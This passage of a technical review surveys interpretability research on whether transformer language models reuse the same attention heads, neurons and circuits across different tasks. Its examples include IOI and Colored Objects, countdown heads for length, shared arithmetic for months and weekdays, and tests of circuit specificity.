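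### How they counted the overlap

For each task and each stage of the tracing, Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads. They then calculated

overlap = heads in both circuits / heads in either circuit = 25 / 32 = 78%

Four heads were only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover head), and three were only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). Measured as a share of the 29 IOI heads, the overlap is 86%. Two random sets of these sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, so chance can't explain the overlap.

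The exact percentage means less, because the overlap depends on the cut-off used to decide which components belong to a circuit. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that included all the components they had already identified in both tasks. In an appendix, they acknowledge that researchers have no settled rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit or for measuring how similar two circuits are.

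"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" also reports overlaps for the "greater than" task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, but calculates them as shares of the "greater than" circuit alone. Of the 18 components in that circuit in GPT-2 Medium, three (17%) were also in the IOI circuit and four (22%) were in the Colored Objects circuit. By the calculation that gave 78% for IOI and Colored Objects, the overlap between "greater than" and IOI would be about 7%, so not every pair of tasks has a high overlap. The three components shared with IOI are induction heads, which respond to the repeated "17".

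### Making one circuit behave like the other

The four heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit are active in that task but don't help. The inhibition heads attend to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their output improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token, the attention sink.

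Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. If the heads worked as they do in IOI, this should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. Changing all four heads raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

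The rise in accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because the experimenters used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was bound to improve accuracy. The response of the later heads is more informative. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. These heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the unaltered heads, those with the largest original effect on the answer also tended to gain the most (correlation 0.69).

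A list of shared heads doesn't establish that the heads affect one another in the same way in both tasks. This experiment tested one such connection, between inhibition heads and mover heads. The researchers used what they knew about these heads from sentences about people to predict correctly what would happen in questions about coloured objects. However, the unaltered model doesn't use that connection well in Colored Objects. The result shows that GPT-2 Medium has a general mechanism for choosing among words in the prompt, but that part of it isn't switched on for this task.

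Merullo and colleagues suggest that the signal reaches the inhibition heads too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have identified the object the question is about by the time it needs to inhibit the others. If so, a deeper model with inhibition heads in later layers might do the task better.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

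Another way to compare two circuits is to ablate everything outside one of them and see whether what remains can do the other task. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* reports this test for three tasks in GPT-2 Small: continuing a series of numerals, of number words and of months. The prompts scattered the series through a text, for example by giving three people's birth months in order and then asking for a fourth. The researchers removed components one at a time and left out any that the model could lose while keeping at least 80% of its logit difference, here measured between the next item and the last one shown. The table gives the share of the full model's logit difference that each circuit achieved:

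| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit failed on the sequence tasks even though this version included every MLP block, so those tasks need particular attention heads. The sequence circuits are not interchangeable either. The number-words circuit contains almost all of the numerals circuit, which explains why it can continue numerals while the numerals circuit does badly on number words. Scores above 100% are possible because a circuit can leave out heads that normally make the right answer less likely.

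Four heads were important in all three tasks, and removing any one of them lowered the logit difference by 28% to 79%. One is a duplicate-token head that also belongs to the IOI circuit. Another attends from each item in a series to the earlier ones, a third moves this information to the end of the prompt, and the fourth is the successor head L9H1. Removing the MLP block in layer 9 had a larger effect than removing any of these heads, lowering the logit difference by over 90%. For most prompts, the logit lens showed the right answer only after that block.

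The successor head also shows why we can't assume that tasks sharing a head use it for the same job. Removing it lowered the logit difference on months by 43%, but its weights don't turn a month into the next one. Given "February", it is more likely to produce "third" than "March". It may help the model count the months, with another component turning the result back into a name, but the experiments do not establish this.

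In Llama-2-7B, the numerals circuit had 86 heads, and only 16 heads were common to all three tasks. Zeroing the heads of any one circuit made the model fail on 92% to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it could do before, while zeroing 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. Arithmetic may therefore use the same heads as counting, although the sequence circuits consist of heads already known to matter for at least one task, and removing so many of them could harm the model's performance in general.

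Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared circuits more finely, using single neuron outputs in attention and MLP blocks. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, which included copying a string, writing it twice ("repeat"), writing its last symbol twice ("echo"), reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end ("shift"). For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of outputs that preserved the model's behaviour when they replaced all the others with averages. These circuits ranged from 13% of the outputs, for copying, to 39%, for the hardest operation.

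Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, using the same formula that gave 78% for Colored Objects. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped with each other by 0.36 to 0.42. Each of these three circuits contains 16% of the outputs, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.09.

More overlap did not mean that one circuit could do the other's work:

| Circuit | Tested on | Overlap of the two circuits | Accuracy |
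|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Swap | 0.42 | 1% |
| Swap | Reverse | 0.42 | 27% |
| Repeat | Copy | 0.27 | 90% |
| Copy | Repeat | 0.27 | 0% |

The last two rows are less surprising than the first two. Writing a string twice includes copying it once, so a repeat circuit needs whatever copying requires. Reversing and swapping both rearrange a string, and their circuits share many parts, but the parts that differ are evidently essential.

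Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every output that belonged to either circuit. The repeat circuit scored 6% on echo and the reverse circuit 0%, but the merged circuit scored 78%. Merging lowered accuracy on the original tasks, from 86% to 69% on repeat and from 96% to 10% on reverse. The swap and reverse circuits scored 7% and 0% on shift separately, and 33% when merged.

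The model may not be building complex abilities by adding simple ones together, since reversing a string doesn't obviously help with writing its last symbol twice. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging the circuits may instead push the model's activations towards those of an operation it can already perform. A merged circuit is also larger than either original, so adding the same number of random outputs to an original would be a useful control. The circuits also depend on the method used to find them, since replacing outputs with zero instead of an average selected noticeably different circuits.

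### The same heads on changed prompts

A circuit might also fail to carry over to a new version of its own task. The IOI circuit's rule is to discard the name that appears twice, which gives no answer if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 Small performs fairly well on such sentences, though it makes more mistakes.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", or added a second sentence as well so that Mary's name appeared three times. They measured logit differences for the full model, for the original circuit, and for new circuits that they traced on the changed prompts:

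| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to ablate every connection outside the circuit. The original circuit's only route from a name to the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John". The test cuts the route from the second "Mary", so the circuit can't detect that her name is repeated too. By keeping only the route from "John", the experimenters in effect give the circuit the right answer.

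Nainani and colleagues then traced how the full model handles the changed sentences. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 new connections for the second mention of Mary and another 10 for the third. The model reuses every head, but the rule has to change, because the inhibition heads now receive a signal about both repeated names and the model still has to favour one.

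The order of the names is part of the explanation. The model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.20 when John did. One of the previous-token heads, L2H2, gave about 57% of its attention to whichever name came first and about 26% to the other. Nainani and colleagues consider this head an important decision point, though they did not work out the whole mechanism. Comparing only lists of heads would have shown no difference between the ordinary and the changed sentences.

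### From shared heads to a shared algorithm

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they had noticed that it resembled IOI. The researchers who compared sequence tasks and string edits also chose tasks they expected to be related, so none of these studies measures what two arbitrary tasks would have in common.

The overlap may also shrink as models grow. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the most direct influence on the answer in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. In both tasks, many of the ten were still mover heads. A larger model has more heads of each type, so it could run the same algorithm with different heads in each task. In that case, counting shared heads would understate the similarity, and a researcher would have to compare what the heads do.

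Leaving out MLP blocks also distorts the count. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium recalls a country's capital with a circuit of seven heads and nine MLP blocks. Four of the seven heads (57%) are mover heads that are also used in IOI and Colored Objects, but they make up only 25% of the whole circuit because the MLP blocks do most of the early processing. For the "greater than" task, counting only heads would put the overlap with IOI at 33%, twice the figure that includes MLP blocks.

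Including whole MLP blocks can instead overstate how much tasks share. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), 14 of the 17 components common to the circuits of six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks count as sharing a block even if they use different neurons in it.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, avoided this by comparing single MLP units, and used 13 more recent models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model solved the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, the researchers estimated how much every unit contributed to the model's own answer, right or wrong, and took the top 1%. The table gives the median accuracy and the average overlap with the circuit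 for digits:

| Format | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in each circuit also belong to the other. This overlap is small for what people would consider the same task, but random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.005.

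Although the overlap was limited, models whose English circuit had more in common with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. This correlation could reflect model size, if larger models have both more overlap and higher accuracy. But within 12 of the 13 models, where size is constant, problems that the model solved in English also engaged the digit circuit more than those it got wrong. When a problem hardly engaged that circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but strong engagement did not guarantee a correct answer. De Varda and colleagues compared engagement with the model's uncertainty about its answer in one model, and uncertainty predicted errors at least as well. They add that finding shared units does not show which computation those units carry out.

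The same uncertainty affects a result in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026). The researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols in varying proportions and looked for the heads through which the proportions changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then removed eight of these heads and had the model read 16 short reports and judge whether more of them supported one state, such as something being open, than its opposite. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers.

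The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might just help to write "yes" and "no". Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the answer words matter. They chose heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then tested the same heads with other answers. Removing those heads eliminated 77% of the effect of the proportions on the choice between "yes" and "no", but only 38% of the effect on the choice between "cat" and "dog".

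## Starting from one mechanism and searching for its uses

Researchers can also look for reuse by starting from one mechanism. They work out how it operates on one task, then search ordinary, unlabelled text for other places where it is active. This search can turn up tasks that nobody had in mind, whereas a comparison of circuits can only find reuse between tasks that someone thought to compare, such as IOI and Colored Objects. Researchers also don't have to trace a new circuit for each task the search finds.

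### Counting down to the end of a sentence

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used this design to study how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps track of length. They began with instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words for targets up to ten, and its median error at 24 words was less than four words.

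The experimenters looked for where the model keeps the target length by patching activations between prompts that asked for different sentence lengths but the same final word. Suppose the model starts both a 6-word and a 10-word sentence with "She watched stars through the". The next word in the short sentence is "telescope", but in the long one that word would come four words too early. They stop the long sentence at this point and replace the activations at one token of its instruction with those from the 6-word prompt. If the logit of "telescope" jumps, those activations carried the target length.

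Patching the token "-word", which follows the number, had this effect from about layer 4 until layer 18 and had very little effect afterwards. The model therefore copies the length to "-word" in its early layers and stops reading it from there after layer 18.

Dunefsky and colleagues then measured the size of the vector each head in layer 18 moved from "-word" to later positions. Only three heads, which they call countdown heads, moved a noticeable amount. L18H28 was most active fairly early in the sentence, L18H24 became active around the middle, and L18H30 peaked right at the end. Their ranges overlap, and their combined output rises smoothly to a peak just before the target length in both short and long sentences. The patching is causal evidence that the model uses the length stored at "-word", but the evidence for the three heads is observational, because nobody removed them to see whether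 the sentences came out at the wrong length.

### Lengths that the model has to infer

Often no instruction states the length. If a text contains two 40-character strings in the same format, a third will probably have 40 characters too. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this with random strings in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They guessed that the model stores each string's length at its closing punctuation mark. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the first two closing marks with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the whole prompt contained shorter strings.

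This result is also causal, but Dunefsky and colleagues replaced everything at the closing marks, so it doesn't establish that the countdown heads read the length there. To test that, they compared the heads' key vectors, which all three countdown heads share. They collected these keys at the ends of base64 strings, at the ends of DNA sequences and at "-word" in the sentence task. For each length in one format, they looked for the length in another format with the most similar key.

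The matches fell close to a straight line, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The slope acts as a conversion rate between units. If the key for an 8-word sentence were most similar to the key for a 40-character string, then the key for a 4-word sentence should be most similar to the key for a 20-character string. The model evidently stores stated and inferred lengths in much the same form. But the comparison is observational. A more direct test would insert the key for a sentence length into a DNA prompt and check whether the sequence ends where the conversion rate predicts.

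### What the search found

To search for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes, which are directions in a model's activations that indicate a particular piece of information. They made one for each distance from the end of a sentence:

probe for distance d = average attention output of layer 18 at distance d − average attention output of layer 18 at all other positions

They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. At each token they took the dot product of the probe and the layer's attention output, and they kept passages in which it reached at least 1.0. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised and labelled these passages, and the researchers picked out the ones they found interesting:

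| Text in which a probe was active | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| Cells of plain-text (ASCII) tables | The width of the cells in the previous row |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of data) | The format, which always has 64 characters |
| Lists of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the chatbot's reply |
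| Rounded numbers | The number of digits to give |
| Haiku | The pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |

Few researchers would have thought to compare tweets with DNA sequences. Nothing in the news articles marks where the tweet begins, so the model has to detect the tweet before it can apply the length limit. The DNA example from the search also gave Dunefsky and colleagues the idea of testing repeated strings.

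This design can't prove that a mechanism is needed in a new setting, only that it is active there. In Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active without helping the model answer. Dunefsky and colleagues did not remove the countdown heads while the model was completing tweets or tables, so it might complete either just as well without them. The probes read the combined output of every head in layer 18, so a head outside the group of three could have activated them. Because the researchers picked the examples by hand, the table gives an idea of the variety of uses but not how common they are, or how often the probes are active when there is nothing to count.

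### The same geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Dunefsky and colleagues recognised the arrangement of the countdown heads' keys from earlier work on a different model and task. In that work, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. When Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

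Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between counts. The model represents the line width along a similar curve, and attention heads called boundary heads compare the two.

A simplified version on a circle shows how this works. Place a count of i characters at the angle iθ and a line width of w at the angle wθ, with θ small enough that the longest line doesn't go all the way round. Suppose a head's QK circuit rotates the count forward by ε characters before comparing it with the width:

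query = (cos θ(i + ε), sin θ(i + ε))

key = (cos θw, sin θw)

attention score = query · key = cos θ(i + ε − w)

The score is highest when i + ε = w, meaning ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly to the previous line break at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. With a single dimension, the score would be proportional to i × w, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match.

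One such head isn't enough, because its output can be similar at two different distances. Gurnee and colleagues found that one boundary head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses several heads with different values of ε, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. The three countdown heads in Llama similarly cover different parts of a sentence.

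In Llama, the countdown heads' keys for target lengths also lie along a curve, and so do their queries for the current position. In L18H24 and L18H30, a query is most similar to a key when the position equals the target length. In L18H28, a query is most similar to the key for a target length greater than the current position, as expected for the head that is active earliest.

Both models also show "ringing", in which the similarity between two lengths falls as the difference between them grows, then rises slightly again. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the alignment of the two curves, which is more specific to comparing a position with a target. Gurnee and colleagues showed mathematically that ringing results from packing many values efficiently into a few dimensions, and it also appears in GPT-2's vectors for token position.

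Causal evidence that a model uses this geometry exists only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that held the character count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also changed whether the model predicted a break by taking a line with 42 characters so far and swapping in the average activations for other counts. Similar interventions on the number of characters remaining also worked. In Llama, the curves have been observed in the keys and queries but not tested by intervention, so the two models share a geometry but may not use it in the same way.

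Gurnee and colleagues also searched for other uses of their counting heads, and used what they found to predict a failure. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters "@@", a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. A model might reasonably start counting there. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code. This causal test changed the text, not the heads themselves.

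### One addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) chose their tasks in advance, but unlike the countdown study, they tested the effect of removing the shared part in every task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out which month comes six months after August by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months as points on a circle and could plausibly find the answer by moving six steps round it.

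They showed this by patching between tasks. For each task, they found a small set of directions that holds the result at the last token after layer 18, then swapped the contents of these directions between tasks. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patches from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks. On months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

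Patching in the other direction revealed the intermediate sum. Inserting the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to make the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across questions about months, the patched model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months, but the patched model output different numbers for them. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time, so many of its errors come from converting the sum to a month.

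The model represents the sum n by its position on several circles at once:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

The circle with period T = 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and the one with T = 10 gives the last digit. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circles for 2, 5 and 10 but not on the one for 20. These periods suit decimal numbers and have no special connection to 7 weekdays, 12 months or 24 hours. Feucht and colleagues located the circles using only addition prompts, then moved the model's activations along them in the other tasks. On average this changed the answers as predicted, but the moves had to be ten times the normal size, and they failed on some prompts.

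Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of the layer 18 MLP block, about 0.2% of the block. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write strongly to the directions holding the sum. With one exception, every neuron that they selected for months, weekdays or hours was also among the 28 for addition. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using questions that cover no more than one full cycle:

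| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | All other neurons in the block zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

Removing 28 neurons did much more harm than removing all the others in the block, so the damage isn't a general effect of zeroing neurons. The damage also occurred on reworded questions. This is stronger evidence of reuse than high overlap between circuits, because the same neurons are needed in all four tasks and patching shows that they produce interchangeable results.

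Weekdays fit the account less well. Patching a weekday result into an addition prompt gave a number four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues could not explain how the model numbers the days, although it clearly uses the 28 neurons for weekdays. They studied only one model and did not test subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July.

### Moving a reasoning step from one problem to another

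Many components may contribute to a step that a model reuses, so some researchers look for shared patterns of activation instead of shared heads or neurons. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in the written reasoning of Microsoft's Phi-4 and related models. The tasks included the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), logic problems, graph navigation and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

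They sorted the activations at one layer into 50 clusters and used a language model to label what the text in each cluster was doing. One cluster corresponded to choosing the nearest city as the next stop. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 heads, chosen with the method used to find FV heads, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model worked on a problem.

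The vector for choosing the nearest city raised the share of routes built that way by 56%, and the vector for generating a route raised the number of routes the model considered by 144%. These are the best results over several layers and strengths. The effects were not very specific, since the nearest-city vector also raised the number of routes by 72% and roughly doubled the number of words about checking.

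The clearest test of transfer between tasks used vectors from short exercises in naming the first or last point of a path. Lippl and colleagues injected these vectors into Phi-4's reasoning about the traveling salesperson problem, just after it had mentioned a route. The first-point vector made the model mention the first city more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the last-point vector had no significant effect on this (p = 0.74). The reverse held for the last city.

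Vectors from the competition problems also had an effect. Those for spatial reasoning and for planning the final answer made the model generate more routes, and more that went to the nearest city. This is weaker evidence that the same step transferred, since planning a final answer doesn't obviously involve listing more routes.

Lippl and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on a task that combined finding the end of a path with choosing the larger reward. The model did poorly without examples, but adding the vectors for both steps brought it nearly to the level it reached with examples. The method failed in some other models. In all these experiments, injecting a vector shows that a model can respond to a step taken from another problem. To show that the model normally uses the same step in both problems, the researchers would also have to remove the vector's direction in each and check whether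 the step disappears.

### Functions shared across programming languages

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents what a program should do separately from the language it should use. A prompt might ask for a Java function that adds up the digits of a number, followed by a formatting instruction that is the same in every prompt. Once the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description. The strongest of the 26 models could still write many of the programs correctly, using information they had stored at the formatting instruction.

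The experimenters then tried to change that stored information from one function to another. If Z(f, λ) is the average stored state for function f in language λ, the edit from an old function to a new one is

edit = average over other languages λ′ of [Z(new function, λ′) − Z(old function, λ′)]

Researchers tried to turn a request for the sum of the digits in Java into a request for their product by calculating the edit from languages such as Rust and Haskell and adding it to the Java state. An edit succeeded only if the resulting program passed six tests. Most edits succeeded in two Gemma 4 models, in Qwen3.6-27B and in RWKV-7, a recurrent network. Edits could also supply both a function and a language when the prompt specified neither. The edits failed in Pythia-6.9B, which had little training on code.

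Christensen and colleagues tested only four functions, all simple operations on the digits of a number, which they chose because the models could write them without seeing the description. In another experiment, each model read one example program in one language, and the experimenters transplanted the state it had stored into a prompt for another language. Where the model could reproduce the function without looking back at the example, 93% to 100% of the transplants worked, depending on the model. However, the stored state partly depends on the language. When the experimenters used an edit taken from Haskell to request a loop, a Gemma model wrote Java in a style closer to Haskell than when they requested the loop in words.

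To see where such states come from, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences that each combined one of three "functions" with one of eight "languages". One model could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, so it had to pass information forward. The other had dense attention, so it could look back at the entire sequence. Both came within 0.001 nats of the lowest possible loss, but edits that supplied a function and a language together worked 99% of the time in the first model and 9% in the second.

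The dense model stored almost nothing at the positions Christensen and colleagues edited. Even with the right prompt, it passed only 8% of the tests once it could no longer attend to the description. It could normally attend to the description at any point, so it had little need to copy the information forward. The first model also had eight layers and the second only four, which might have contributed to the gap. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a reusable state at any particular position, though Christensen and colleagues point out that the dense model could still have one elsewhere. The same edits also largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, a capable language model, which may keep its information about the task at the description's tokens or spread it across the code it has already written.

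## Testing whether shared parts are specific to related tasks

When two related tasks share parts of a model, those parts may carry out a method that suits both tasks, or they may be necessary for almost every task. An MLP block that prepares every token for later layers would appear in the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, and also in the circuit for adding numbers. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check whether removing the shared parts also harms unrelated tasks.

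In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested whether shared parts are specific to related tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

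### How they built and compared the circuits

Patching every part of a model separately takes a long time, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects instead. They took pairs of prompts with different answers, such as two different sums, and calculated for each part

estimated effect = (output on the changed prompt − output on the original) · average gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the right answer changes as the part's output changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced this method, called EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for a part that matters. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the credit for the answer among the parts of each layer.

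The researchers built circuits from two kinds of unit. Component-level units were whole attention heads or MLP blocks, and the models had between 234 and 1,188 of them. Neuron-level units were single MLP neurons, and the models had between about 229,000 and 350,000. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half the examples.

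A circuit is consistent if the model uses mostly the same parts for every example of the task. Li and Subramani measured this as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If the circuit for "47 + 63" has 24 parts and 21 of them are in the addition circuit, reuse for that example is 88%.

They compared the circuits of different tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The same formula gave 78% for IOI and Colored Objects.

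Two circuits of 20 parts each that share 15 have 25 distinct parts in total, so their index is 15 / 25 = 0.6. Two random sets of 20 from the 234 components of Gemma 2 2B would share 20 × 20 / 234 ≈ 1.7 parts on average, for an index of about 0.04.

Overlap doesn't show whether the shared parts matter, so Li and Subramani also zeroed each circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task:

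specificity gap = accuracy a task loses without its own circuit − average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit

Suppose the score on addition falls by 60 points without the addition circuit, and by an average of 58 points without one of the other five circuits. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition.

### Consistent components and specific neurons

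The table gives median reuse and the average specificity gap. The fourth column shows how much more accuracy the model loses from removing a task's circuit than from removing a random set with the same mix of heads and blocks, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Unit | Method | Reuse | Extra loss compared with random removal | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
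| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

The component circuits were mostly the same from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit did barely more harm than removing another task's. In the neuron circuits, few neurons recurred across examples, but those that did mattered much more for their own task than for others. The Jaccard index for the neuron circuits of two tasks was at most 0.19, except for the two parts of ARC, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

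Replacing outputs with averages instead of zero gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. IOI did not fit the pattern for neurons, because removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific parts within the component circuits. They kept only components selected in every example of a task, compared two tasks at a time, and removed the shared components separately from those found in only one circuit. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Removing those exclusive to addition, however, eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and, on average, 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

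A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. The results resembled those for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Reuse averaged 17% for features and 9% for neurons, while for components it was at least 91% on every task. The feature circuits were much smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

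The IOI result helps explain the low reuse. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary between examples. A mover head is the same component whether it copies "Mary" or "Anna", but the features for the two names differ, so a general mechanism can look inconsistent when researchers divide it into small enough units.

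### The components shared by all six tasks

The 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three of its 672 attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attended from the end of each prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

L4H10 gave 76% of its attention to the special token at the start of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt, so it behaves as an attention sink. L15H18 gave 74% to the body of the prompt, a larger share than for 99.9% of the model's heads. Much of this went to the tokens that mattered for the task, including 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI. L9H21 divided most of its attention between the start of the text and the body. On the multiple-choice tasks, it gave the answer labels more attention than about 90% of heads did.

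L15H18 is plausibly a general-purpose head, since it attends to relevant words in very different prompts. But its attention alone doesn't show whether it helps the model answer. The contribution of the 14 MLP blocks to each task is also unknown.

### Coarse units or general-purpose machinery

Li and Subramani discuss two possible explanations for the overlap. One is that circuit discovery has failed to separate the tasks. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks may rely on different features in the same block and still count as sharing it. The other is that training favours general-purpose operations, such as retrieving information from the context, because they help a model handle new situations. In that case, the shared parts would be worth studying in their own right.

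If the overlap comes from analysing the model in coarse units, most of it should disappear when researchers divide the shared blocks into smaller parts. If the blocks instead do the same job in each task, some of the same smaller parts should matter across tasks, and results transferred from one task to another should still be usable. Tasks that rely more on general-purpose parts might also generalise better to new inputs.

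For MLP blocks and unrelated tasks, the evidence favours the first explanation, because the overlap nearly disappeared at the neuron level. Related tasks can still share neurons, as Feucht and colleagues found for addition and calendar questions.

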